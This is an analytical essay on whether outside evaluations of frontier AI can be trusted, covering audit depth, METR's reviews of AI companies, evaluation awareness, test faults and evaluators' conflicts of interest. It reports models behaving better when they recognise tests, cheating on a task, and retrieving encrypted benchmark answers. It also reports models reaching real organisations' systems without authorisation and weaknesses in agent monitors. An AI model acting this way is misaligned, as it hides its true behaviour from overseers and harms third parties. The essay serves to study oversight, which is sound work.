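Level 3 is meant to catch most concealment. The auditor would need white-box access to every model and a full account of how the company uses its computing power, because an unexplained gap might be a secret training run. Brundage and colleagues call this accounting technically challenging. Secure methods for giving outsiders deep access were also immature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried one, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Level 4 would add tamper-evident records across all of the company's computers, physical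 tests of sample chips, unannounced inspections, and several audit teams that share no equipment or software. It is meant to satisfy someone who assumes that the company will cheat at every opportunity, such as a rival government checking compliance with a treaty. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

Anyone relying on an evaluation can use the third column of the table now, before the higher levels are available. If they already have good reason to think a company is honest, a level 2 audit resolves most of their remaining doubts. A level 1 audit is almost no help to someone who doubts the company's honesty.

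### From the employee to the public

Much of what evaluators know about a company reaches the public through a chain of testimony. An engineer tells her employer how she trained a model, the employer tells the evaluator, and the evaluator tells the public. If each statement were accurate 95% of the time, and nobody corrected an earlier mistake, the public would get an accurate account about 86% of the time (0.95³).

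METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows such a chain in unusual detail. Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR agreed after spending about two months reviewing the full report, an internal critique of it and other unpublished material.

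METR could not verify everything it read. It gave Anthropic an *assurance checklist*, a list of assumptions its judgement would depend on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. Two of these were that Anthropic had not trained the model to conceal an ability, and that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly in a test. METR had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were given in good faith.

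METR also tried to get information independent of the company's official answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had completed one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency but is weak evidence. If one employee in five had known of a discrepancy, an interview with a randomly chosen employee would have missed it 80% of the time, and volunteers are not a random sample.

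Anthropic changed at least one of its answers after METR questioned it. Anthropic had first indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, so it revised parts of its report. METR did not accuse anyone of lying, and it is more likely that the people who filled in the checklist did not know.

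Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a later surprise of this kind. Several misconfigurations had caused some of the company's training runs to train on a model's chain of thought, which Anthropic works hard to avoid because it could teach a model to hide its reasoning. A developer's firsthand knowledge of its own training can therefore be incomplete.

Goldman explains that Burge, much like Lackey, thinks a hearer's justification depends partly on the speaker's. If they are right, an unfounded answer early in the chain weakens the justification of everyone who later relies on it, and METR's follow-up question about training helped every reader.

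METR had itself measured the time horizons of Opus 4 and 4.1, so it did not depend on Anthropic for everything. The models' limited abilities were a large part of its reason for agreeing. A model that often fails at tasks longer than tens of minutes will probably fail at complicated sabotage too, even if its makers are mistaken about how they trained it.

### What four companies let METR see

For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR studied companies rather than a single model's release. According to METR, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and unpublished information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR described this access as more direct than in its earlier projects. It had critiqued Anthropic's argument in the Opus 4 review, but this time it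 gathered evidence and built its own argument.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists that evidence, some of which depends on the companies much more than the rest. METR assessed the agents' abilities with six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges. A reader who trusts METR can rely on those results without trusting Google or Meta. To judge whether agents would attempt something harmful, METR used published incidents, cheating in its own tests, and incidents that companies reported to it privately. A company that missed an incident, or didn't disclose one, would have made its agents look better behaved than they were.

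The companies' word mattered most for monitoring. METR concluded that reading the models' reasoning was likely to work as a safeguard, because the models needed written reasoning for hard tasks. METR could partly test that need itself by measuring how the models performed without written reasoning. But it also relied on the companies' statements that they had not *intentionally* trained the reasoning to look legible. Those statements don't rule out accidental training, such as Anthropic's on chains of thought, so a company could make one truthfully and still have a model whose reasoning was misleading.

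Anthropic let a METR researcher spend several weeks inside the company testing the software that watches its AI agents. The researcher found weaknesses, though METR thought current models would find it very hard to exploit them without revealing this in their reasoning. An Anthropic employee had started the project separately, and METR said it would welcome similar ones elsewhere. For Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR had the companies' descriptions of their monitoring but reports no comparable access to test it.

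Anthropic's monitoring has known weaknesses because someone examined it, and a reader might wrongly take the lack of similar findings about the other three companies as a good sign. METR also tried not to invite prominent comparisons between the companies. Its report therefore supports a conclusion about the four companies together much better than a ranking of them.

### When the model recognises the test

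Even an evaluator with excellent access may see only how a model behaves in tests. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

Most current models seem to have this ability to some degree. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on six models in which a simple classifier used each model's internal activity to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, it picked out the test more than 70% of the time for every model, against 50% for guessing. This shows that the models contain the information, but not that they use it. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

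Estimates of how often models recognise tests depend heavily on how researchers measure it. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, searched the models' visible reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. It found such signs in 19% of episodes where the model gave a single response and 6% of those where it controlled the robot step by step. Such searches can miss a good deal. In June 2026 Anthropic described its Mythos 5 model's awareness of tests as "significant, and not always verbalized".

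For the newer Mythos 5.2, Anthropic therefore also looked inside the model. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that a reviewer with tools for reading the model's internal state went through the test transcripts, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, meaning that awareness of the test appeared to shape a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier Anthropic models were between 32% and 36%.

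None of these figures is very stable. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found that the ranking of models by awareness could change depending on which model had written the "ordinary" conversations used for comparison. Prompts that brought out the ability well in one model did little better than chance with others. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a replication with 37 openly available models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

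A relying party needs to know how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, and the evidence on this conflicts. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes giving two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% after the experimenter added one sentence telling it that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task, but a buyer who saw only the 7% would have underestimated the cheating by a factor of about five.

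OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared six models' conduct in safety tests with their conduct in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose greatly improved its conduct if the stated purpose was correct and greatly worsened it if not. This may also explain Fable 5.2's behaviour, since the added sentence told the model what the benchmark measured.

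*SayDo* falls between these results. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because a scene with an obvious hazard could make a model both more suspicious and more careful. Even if it did, the overall rate would change only modestly. If the model suspected a test in a fifth of episodes, an evaluator would measure 36% instead of 39%. Suspicion that doesn't appear in the model's reasoning could mislead an evaluator much more, because nobody could correct for it.

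In the hospital example, a pass lowered the chance of a flaw from 20% to 7.3%. If flawed systems passed 70% of the time instead of 30% because many of them recognised the test, a pass would lower it only to about 15.6% (140 flawed systems among 900 that passed). For the pass rate to rise that much, about 57% of flawed systems would have to recognise the test and behave perfectly. How often sound systems recognised it would make no difference, since they would have behaved well anyway. So the managers can't simply put a published awareness rate of 43% into the formula. They would need to know how often a flawed system notices the test and hides its flaw.

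A bad result keeps much more of its value as evidence than a good one. If the same evaluator failed the hospital's system, the chance of a flaw would still rise from 20% to 60%.

Evaluators have sometimes responded by withholding judgement. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. This apparently refers to Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said it was not publishing full results from its tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 for blackmail and other extreme misconduct, because the model had shown clear signs of recognising all three scenarios. Anthropic did not trust that the model's behaviour in them represented what it would do in reality. In both cases, the evaluators treated the model's awareness as an undercutting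 defeater.

Hsu and Arnesen's method is better than giving up, because it measures the gap between tests and real use. But they had access to OpenAI's records of real use. An outside evaluator would have to get such records from the company or take its word for the size of the gap.

### Faults in the test itself

Some tests stop being informative because the leading models all score near the maximum. Researchers call these tests *saturated*. Anthropic began its hacking tests in February 2025 with a set of 40 challenges and has since had to add harder benchmarks. If two models solve all 40 challenges, an evaluator cannot tell from the scores which is more dangerous, or by how much.

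Saturation does most harm to arguments that a model is safe because it is incapable, since an evaluator can't make that argument without being able to tell how strong the model is. METR's agreement about Opus 4 relied on such an argument. In the same review, METR warned that ruling out dangerous abilities in future models would take harder and more realistic thresholds. It recommended finding ways to set an upper limit on the abilities of models that could do tasks that take tens or hundreds of hours. By July 2026, its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were too far apart to set that limit.

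A high score may also measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where a model recognised a public test and obtained the encrypted answers. The scoring program would have counted those answers as correct, although the model had not found them through the web research the test was meant to measure.

Evaluators can even be wrong about how their own test is set up. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during hacking exercises and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The exercises involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, one of Anthropic's outside evaluators. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because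 of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company noticed, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

These models mistook real systems for part of a simulation, the opposite of recognising a test, which makes their conduct hard to interpret. Anthropic's newest model stopped when it realised that its target was real, and an older one carried on. But the company warned that three uncontrolled incidents were a poor basis for comparing models.

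Spot checks would probably have missed all this. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the incidents in six of them. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. In its August follow-up, Anthropic acknowledged that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact, and that outside evaluations were the biggest gap in its monitoring. It now asks outside testers who use pre-release models with reduced hacking safeguards to confirm before each evaluation that the test environment is sealed, check that every challenge is solvable, and monitor the runs as they happen.

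Neither reading Irregular's results nor interviewing its staff could have revealed the fault, because the staff sincerely believed that the environment was sealed. A record that somebody had tested the seal would have helped. Evaluators seldom publish such routine details, but these details are among the few signs of competence that a layperson can understand.

### How long a finding lasts

Even a correct finding describes a system only as it was when it was evaluated. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models, the software around them and the uses they allow.

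Suppose the hospital's system gets an update every month, and each update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious flaw. If no update removed a flaw, the chance of a flaw would rise from 7.3% just after the evaluator's pass to about 27% a year later, which is higher than before the evaluation. Nobody would have lied or made a mistake, but the unchanged report would no longer reflect the risk.

Information about other models can also make a finding out of date. In the document accompanying its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, some of which involved earlier models.

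Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the conditions under which a finding holds and to withdraw the finding automatically if any of them fails. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would continuously monitor smaller changes. METR has taken a step towards this by planning to repeat its study of the four companies in late 2026. Until such practices are common, the hospital can protect itself fairly easily by asking the seller what has changed since the date on the report.

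### Is an expert's verdict worth having?

Everything so far assumes that an evaluator with good access and sound tests would judge the risk better than other people. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, disputes this for experts in general. He argues that a person's judgement is evidence for a claim only if that person is reliable, and that, as with a watch, being right 55% of the time is not enough. He cites studies in which experts who had to forecast, diagnose or decide under uncertainty often did no better than novices, or than chance.

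He adds that experts share most of the biases of laypeople. Irrelevant numbers sway judges, and the wording of a choice sways doctors. In a study that bears directly on evaluators, expert programmers, like beginners, tended to test software with data that fitted what they already believed about it.

Mizrahi's critics include Seidel, who calls him a "radical sceptic about expertise", and Walton, who complains that he ignores the other premises in a proper argument from expert opinion. Mizrahi's own survey of the research is also less one-sided than his conclusion, since it includes a study in which non-experts were more prone than experts to favour a particular brand. His watch example shows less than he thinks, because even a source that is only slightly better than chance provides some evidence. If a source is right 55% of the time on a yes-or-no question, whichever answer is true, its likelihood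 ratio is about 1.2 (0.55 divided by 0.45), and its reassurance would lower the hospital's 20% to 17%.

A better reply is that such studies typically compare experts and novices looking at the same material. METR had seen four companies' internal models and unpublished information about how staff used them, and the civil servant had not. Its report can therefore be worth hearing even if its staff reasoned no better than she would have with the same evidence.

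Mizrahi is more persuasive about forecasts of catastrophe, where evaluators get little feedback on whether they were right. He suggests that if there is independent evidence for a claim, people should "cut the middleman" and use the evidence directly. For AI, this means trusting an evaluator's measurements more than its overall verdict, because a second team could check the measurements, while the verdict may reflect the biases Mizrahi describes.

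This seems right as a rule of thumb, with two qualifications. First, some measurements are much better than others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* gave little weight to benchmarks of models' inclination to misbehave, even though they produce precise numbers. Second, a measurement alone does not settle whether the minister should take emergency measures. If the civil servant disregards METR's verdict and uses only its figures, she has to work out for herself what the figures imply about the risk, and the studies Mizrahi cites give her no reason to think she would do this better than METR.

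## When does a conflict of interest cancel a favourable report?

Suppose the hospital's managers are satisfied that the evaluator tested the right version of the drug-order system and had enough access to find a serious flaw. Then they learn that the company selling the system paid for the evaluation. They now have to consider whether the evaluator would have reported a serious flaw if it had found one.

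The evaluator has a *conflict of interest* because its job is to judge impartially, but it also has a reason to prefer one answer. A conflict depends on someone's situation rather than their conduct, so a referee whose daughter plays for one of the teams has a conflict even if every decision he makes is right.

### What an evaluator might stand to lose

People usually think first of payment by the company being evaluated, because an evaluator that wants another contract has a reason not to upset the client. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), from the evaluator Apollo Research, nevertheless argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated, and uses larger, well-established industries as the model for AI evaluation.

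METR refuses payment but acknowledges that developers give it "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. When METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices in October 2026, Anthropic also supplied equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Payment in kind can matter as much as cash if the evaluator would otherwise have had to buy what it received. Help that is useful only for the evaluation is less worrying.

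A health inspector has a legal right to enter a restaurant's kitchen, but an AI evaluator usually needs an invitation. METR lists 15 reports on its evaluations of models, and it produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three concerned Chinese models that anyone could download. Even an evaluator that isn't paid by a developer may lose the chance to test its unreleased models if it offends the developer. Some organisations depend less on this access. Buck Shlegeris says that being shut out by developers would be a bummer for Redwood Research but would not threaten its existence.

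A conflict of interest can also arise when a tester hopes to work for the developer one day, or when an evaluator's owners hope to sell it their firm. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners are not eager to sell, but they know that OpenAI could make another offer. Goodfire's assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

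Other conflicts can arise without any dealings between the evaluator and the developer. A donor may support the evaluator while owning shares in the developer. A tester may have friends at the developer whom a bad report would embarrass. The two organisations may also share beliefs about which dangers are serious, perhaps because their staff studied together and read the same things. An evaluator with no money or friends at stake could then, in good faith, overlook the same dangers as the developer. A disclosure statement is unlikely to mention this, because people rarely know which of their beliefs are mistaken.

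A conflict of interest can also give an evaluator a reason to overstate risks. METR depends on donations, and some of its donors presumably give because they worry about losing control of AI, so frightening findings might help it raise money. A reader who suspects METR of this motive should trust its warnings less and its favourable reports more.

### How suspicion changes the sums

The conflict of interest is an undercutting defeater. The news that the seller paid for the evaluation gives the managers a reason to think that the drug-order system might have passed even with a serious flaw, but it does not make the system any more dangerous.

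The effect of a conflict of interest depends on how likely the evaluator is to be *captured*, meaning it has come to serve the company it examines. Suppose the managers put this chance at 25%, and think a captured evaluator would pass 80% of flawed systems and 98% of sound ones, instead of the usual 30% and 95%. Averaged over both possibilities, a flawed system has a 42.5% chance of passing (0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 80%) and a sound one has a 95.75% chance. If 200 of 1,000 systems are flawed, 85 flawed systems and 766 sound ones would pass. The chance of a flaw after a pass is therefore 85 in 851, or 10%, up from 7.3%.

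That changes the decision of the hospital whose pharmacist checks every order, because it could accept a risk of at most 9.1%. For this hospital, the conflict cancels the report once the chance of capture exceeds about 16%.

The report still has some value as evidence at that point. Even if the managers were certain that the evaluator was captured, a pass would lower their estimate of the chance of a flaw from 20% to 17%. A fail would be almost as informative under the original 25% suspicion as under no suspicion, raising the estimate to 77% instead of 78%.

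Philosophers disagree about whether merely having a reason to question a speaker can leave a hearer unjustified in believing what the speaker says. The managers don't have to settle this, because they can discount the report in proportion to their suspicion. But they still have to estimate how strong that suspicion should be, and the 25% figure was a guess.

The managers can use the evaluator's record to improve their guess about whether it is captured. Goldman points out that what you learn about a speaker can strengthen your justification as well as defeat it. If a stranger tells you an advanced theorem, it matters whether he turns out to be a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old. In the hospital's case, an uncaptured evaluator would fail 18% of the systems it tested and a captured one only 5.6%. Seeing it fail a single system should lower the managers' suspicion from 25% to about 9%.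 If it then passed the next system, the chance that the system had a flaw would be 8.3%, which is low enough for the hospital to go ahead. If the evaluator instead passed 20 systems in a row, the chance that it was captured would rise to about 85%. This assumes that one in five of those systems had a flaw, and the evaluator might simply have been given good ones. A captured evaluator that understood this could protect its reputation by occasionally failing a system from a company it did not mind offending.

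Sometimes a conflict does suggest that a system is flawed. Companies often choose their own evaluators, and a company that knows its product is bad has more reason to choose a friendly one. If half of the companies with flawed systems pick a captured evaluator, but only a fifth of those with sound systems do, then learning that this evaluator is captured should raise the managers' estimate of the chance of a flaw from 20% to 38%. A favourable report then lowers it only to 34%, which is still higher than before they heard of the evaluation. The managers should therefore ask who chose the evaluator as well as who paid.

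### Drugs, bonds and chimneys

Goldman's figures on cancer drugs come from Mark Friedberg and colleagues (1999), who collected 44 economic analyses of whether six new drugs were worth their cost. Conclusions were unfavourable in 38% of the analyses sponsored by nonprofits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Only ten of the 44 analyses reached unfavourable conclusions, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable.

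A later review covered far more studies and found a smaller difference. In *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results on effectiveness and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Their conclusions also agreed less often with their results. Yet their methods were no worse by the usual tests, and they more often kept patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. A reader who checked only the methods section would therefore probably not have noticed anything wrong.

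Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) reviewed trials in which the makers of rival antipsychotic drugs had compared their products head to head. In 90% of the company-sponsored trials, the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug. Olanzapine beat risperidone, risperidone beat quetiapine, and quetiapine beat olanzapine, so companies sponsoring studies of better drugs can't fully explain the results. Heres and colleagues suspected that the results were influenced by choices such as the dose of the competing drug and the selection of patients. An AI evaluator makes similar choices when it decides which tasks to set a model and how long to let it try.

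These studies compare what different sponsors happened to fund, but Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same criminal offenders from their files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous. The effect was larger on a scale that required judgement about an offender's personality than on one that mostly counted facts such as past convictions. If AI evaluators are similar, a conflict of interest should reduce a reader's trust in a judgement such as "the risk is low" more than in a count such as "it succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts".

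Credit ratings provide a cleaner test of how payment affects an evaluator's judgement. Moody's and Standard & Poor's rate bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Both originally charged investors, but Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's did in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher on average. Once Standard & Poor's did the same, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where the agency had more to gain from pleasing the borrower, such as those expected to bring larger fees.

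Payment can corrupt a whole system of audits, as Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain factories to have their pollution measured every year by a private auditor, whom the factory chose and paid. These auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their chimney smoke. When the researchers had independent engineers repeat the measurements, the engineers found that 59% did. If every violation the auditors reported was real, they were passing about 88% of the factories that broke the limit, which is a worse record than that of the hypothetical captured evaluator in the hospital example.

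*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed the audit rules for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent engineers to re-measure a sample of their readings. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. The paper reports that false findings of compliance fell by 80% and that the factories under the new rules polluted less. The same audit firms reported more truthfully at these factories than at those still under the old rules, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

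The experiment introduced random assignment, the common fund and repeated measurements together, so we can't tell how much of this came from each. The result also applies only partly to AI. An engineer can put a probe into the same chimney a week later and compare the reading with the auditor's. Someone could likewise repeat an evaluator's hacking test, but nobody can check an estimate of the risk of catastrophe by measuring that risk again.

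### When the adviser admits it

When a conflict of interest can't be removed, the usual remedy is to disclose it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this remedy in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked students to estimate the value of the coins in a jar after seeing it only briefly and from a distance. Other students, acting as advisers, could examine the jar closely before suggesting a value to the estimators.

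The estimators earned more for being accurate. Advisers who also earned more when the estimator was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers who earned more when the estimator guessed high suggested about $20 if the estimators did not know about this incentive, and about $24 if they did.

When the conflict was disclosed, the advisers raised their suggestions by $4, but the estimators discounted the advice by only about $2.70 more, so they did worse than estimators who knew nothing about the conflict. Cain and his colleagues suggest that the advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or because they felt exaggeration was fair once the estimators had been warned.

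The students had no reputations to protect and could not get rid of the conflict. In later experiments by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein (2014), advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict, and having to disclose it led more of them to refuse. Evaluators are somewhere between these two groups, because they can refuse a fee to avoid having to disclose it but cannot refuse access if they evaluate unreleased models.

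Late disclosure has its own drawbacks, as the AI field learned from FrontierMath, a mathematics test that the research institute Epoch AI released in November 2024. Dozens of mathematicians wrote its problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, far more than any earlier model. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the test. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and many of the mathematicians had not known it was involved. Epoch apologised for not having been more open and said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure. It also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

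None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. But people who had admired the score in December had to reconsider it in January, when the story became widely known, and they could no longer easily tell which of their beliefs depended on it. Epoch itself tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and reported about 10%. The lower figure may reflect less computing power or a different selection of problems. An evaluator eager to please its funder would probably have been reluctant to publish it.

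Even when an evaluator promptly discloses that the developer funded its work, readers learn only the direction of a possible bias, not its size. An evaluator with several clients could give readers more useful information by publishing how often it has found serious faults in the products of companies that pay it, compared with the products of companies that don't.

### The dispute over METR and Anthropic

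In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators such as METR with access like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) replied that METR was not independent of Anthropic and had too few people to watch the company, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had.

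The complaints about METR's staff and authority are not really about conflicts of interest. Gyges gives METR's size as about 35 employees, against thousands at Anthropic, and doubts that even a handful of them evaluate models. METR's website named 25 technical staff in November, and six METR employees now work inside Anthropic. That is enough to answer Gyges's doubt, but not to watch everything the company does. A shortage of staff affects how many problems METR will miss, but gives it no motive to hide the ones it finds. An evaluator also doesn't need power over a company to be believed, although one whose access the company can end may choose its words carefully.

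Gyges calls METR's lack of independence his most serious objection. His best evidence is METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, that hosts staff from some of those companies. Gyges also argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the rules for accountants, who could not audit people they had lived with or dated. That is his opinion of how the rules would apply, and the comparison is not evidence about anyone at METR. He also calls Amodei's analogy with banking a malicious lie, but his argument cannot establish Amodei's motives.

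Gyges is right that METR gets to use models for free. His estimate that this is worth many millions of dollars is plausible, but METR's website doesn't put a value on it. His claim that METR's staff draw "non-profit salaries" is weaker, because METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those of leading AI laboratories. Such salaries should make jobs at Anthropic less tempting, though a base salary does not include shares, which can be worth far more.

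His argument about METR's donors is more complicated. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is a major funder of AI safety work and funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. METR left the centre to become a separate nonprofit in December 2023, according to its *Updates* page. Coefficient Giving's main backers have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei.

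Gyges adds that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that Coefficient Giving had funded the programme. He thinks everyone probably understood that the money would end up at METR, but admits he "can't prove" it. METR's published list of supporters includes neither RAND nor Coefficient Giving, though METR doesn't say the list is complete.

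METR's list of donors includes Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is Jaan Tallinn. Anthropic announced in 2021 that both men had invested in its first large funding round. They may have sold their shares since then, but if they haven't, METR has donors who would profit from Anthropic's success. METR's rule against donations from employees of frontier AI companies does not cover investors.

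How worrying this is depends on whether a donor would put the value of his shares ahead of an honest evaluation, and whether METR would notice and go along with it. People who chose to fund evaluations seem unlikely to put their shares first. METR could also afford to lose one of these donors, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

Anthropic says that independent evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial criterion, since it takes no money from developers and could probably buy the tokens it now gets for free. Whether it meets the operational one depends on whether needing Anthropic's permission to study its unreleased models counts as dependence. Everyone else needs that permission too, so if needing it counts, no evaluator of unreleased models is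 independent.

METR's list of updates contains no reply to Gyges. Nine days after his essay appeared, Cotra published her warning that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She did not mention the charge of bias, but she seems to agree with him that people should not mistake METR for a bank regulator.

### What METR's conduct suggests

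METR has published findings that a captured evaluator would have had reason to omit. In October 2026 a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents, and METR announced that they had found several new weaknesses. In November METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold. These findings make it less likely that METR is captured.

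They lower it by less than the hospital's arithmetic implies, because they do the companies fairly little harm. A developer may even welcome hearing about a weakness it can fix. In November METR still agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk had been low, so it's unclear how METR would behave if its honest verdict would seriously damage a company it relies on for access.

Outsiders also can't easily tell when a reviewer has become too lenient. A draft of METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed 3 and 9. METR explained that Anthropic had dealt with many of the issues by improving its report, which is what a good review should achieve. But a reviewer who dropped half its complaints to please the developer would produce the same numbers. METR did at least disclose the earlier count, which such a reviewer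 would probably have kept quiet about.

A developer can influence an evaluation without paying for it. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement. It drafted a summary for Anthropic's system card, Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and METR approved the final version, according to a note at the top of the summary (METR, 2026). The summary states that it is "unlikely" that the model can fully automate AI research and development, but a reader cannot tell whether that word was in METR's draft. METR's approval means that it stands by the wording, but an evaluator on friendly terms with a developer might approve a milder word than an evaluator with no ties to the developer would have chosen.

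Gyges has shown that METR has conflicts of interest, but his evidence would look the same whether or not they had distorted any of its findings. It is reasonable to rely on METR's measurements and criticisms much as before, and to be more careful with a reassuring judgement that METR reached in private and that could easily have gone the other way. For the minister's decision about emergency measures, the civil servant could look for a favourable judgement from someone outside METR's circle of friends and donors. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts and publish the results. This would help readers who cannot find out who knows whom, though they would be relying on a firm that METR had chosen and paid.

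### Who else could pay?

Donors already pay for METR's work, so it doesn't have to fear losing a client. A reader of its reports should ask what the donors want rather than what the developer was buying. The donors' influence is easier to judge if the evaluator publishes the size of each donation along with the names, because an organisation can more easily risk disappointing one of 50 small donors than its only large one.

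Governments can also fund evaluators, as Britain does with its AI Security Institute. Its staff do not need a developer's money or a philanthropist's approval. But ministers may want to attract AI companies to the country, or to avoid admitting that they let a dangerous product onto the market. This arrangement is most useful to readers who trust the government on other technical matters, and may be of no use to readers in a rival country.

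If 100 hospitals split the cost of evaluating the drug-order system equally, the evaluator's clients would be the buyers whom a false pass would hurt. A favourable report would then deserve more confidence, for the same reason that credit agencies gave lower ratings when investors paid for them. But a hospital that had not paid would soon hear the result from one that had. Economists often suggest that cheap photocopying helped to end investor-paid credit ratings, because investors could copy the agencies' manuals instead of buying them.

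An insurer that has to pay for any harm an AI system causes has a strong reason to find the system's flaws before insuring it. If it accepts the risk at a low price, it backs its favourable opinion with its own money, which no ordinary evaluator does. This works for harms such as wrong drug doses, but it works badly for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the insurer, because the insurer cannot lose more than it owns and has no financial reason to worry about losses beyond that.

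Developers could also keep paying for evaluations through a common fund, with someone else choosing the evaluator, as in Gujarat. If this reduced the chance of capture from 25% to 5%, the chance that a system that passed has a flaw would fall from 10% to 7.9%, and the first hospital could use the system again. The fund would have to pay the evaluator the same fee whatever it found, and a second team would have to repeat some of the evaluator's tests without warning. Apollo Research could then be paid fairly, as it wants, without owing anything to the company it was examining. But the developer would still decide how much the evaluator could see, so a common fund would do little for a reader who worries mainly about access.

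## Can you believe a conclusion when the evidence is withheld?

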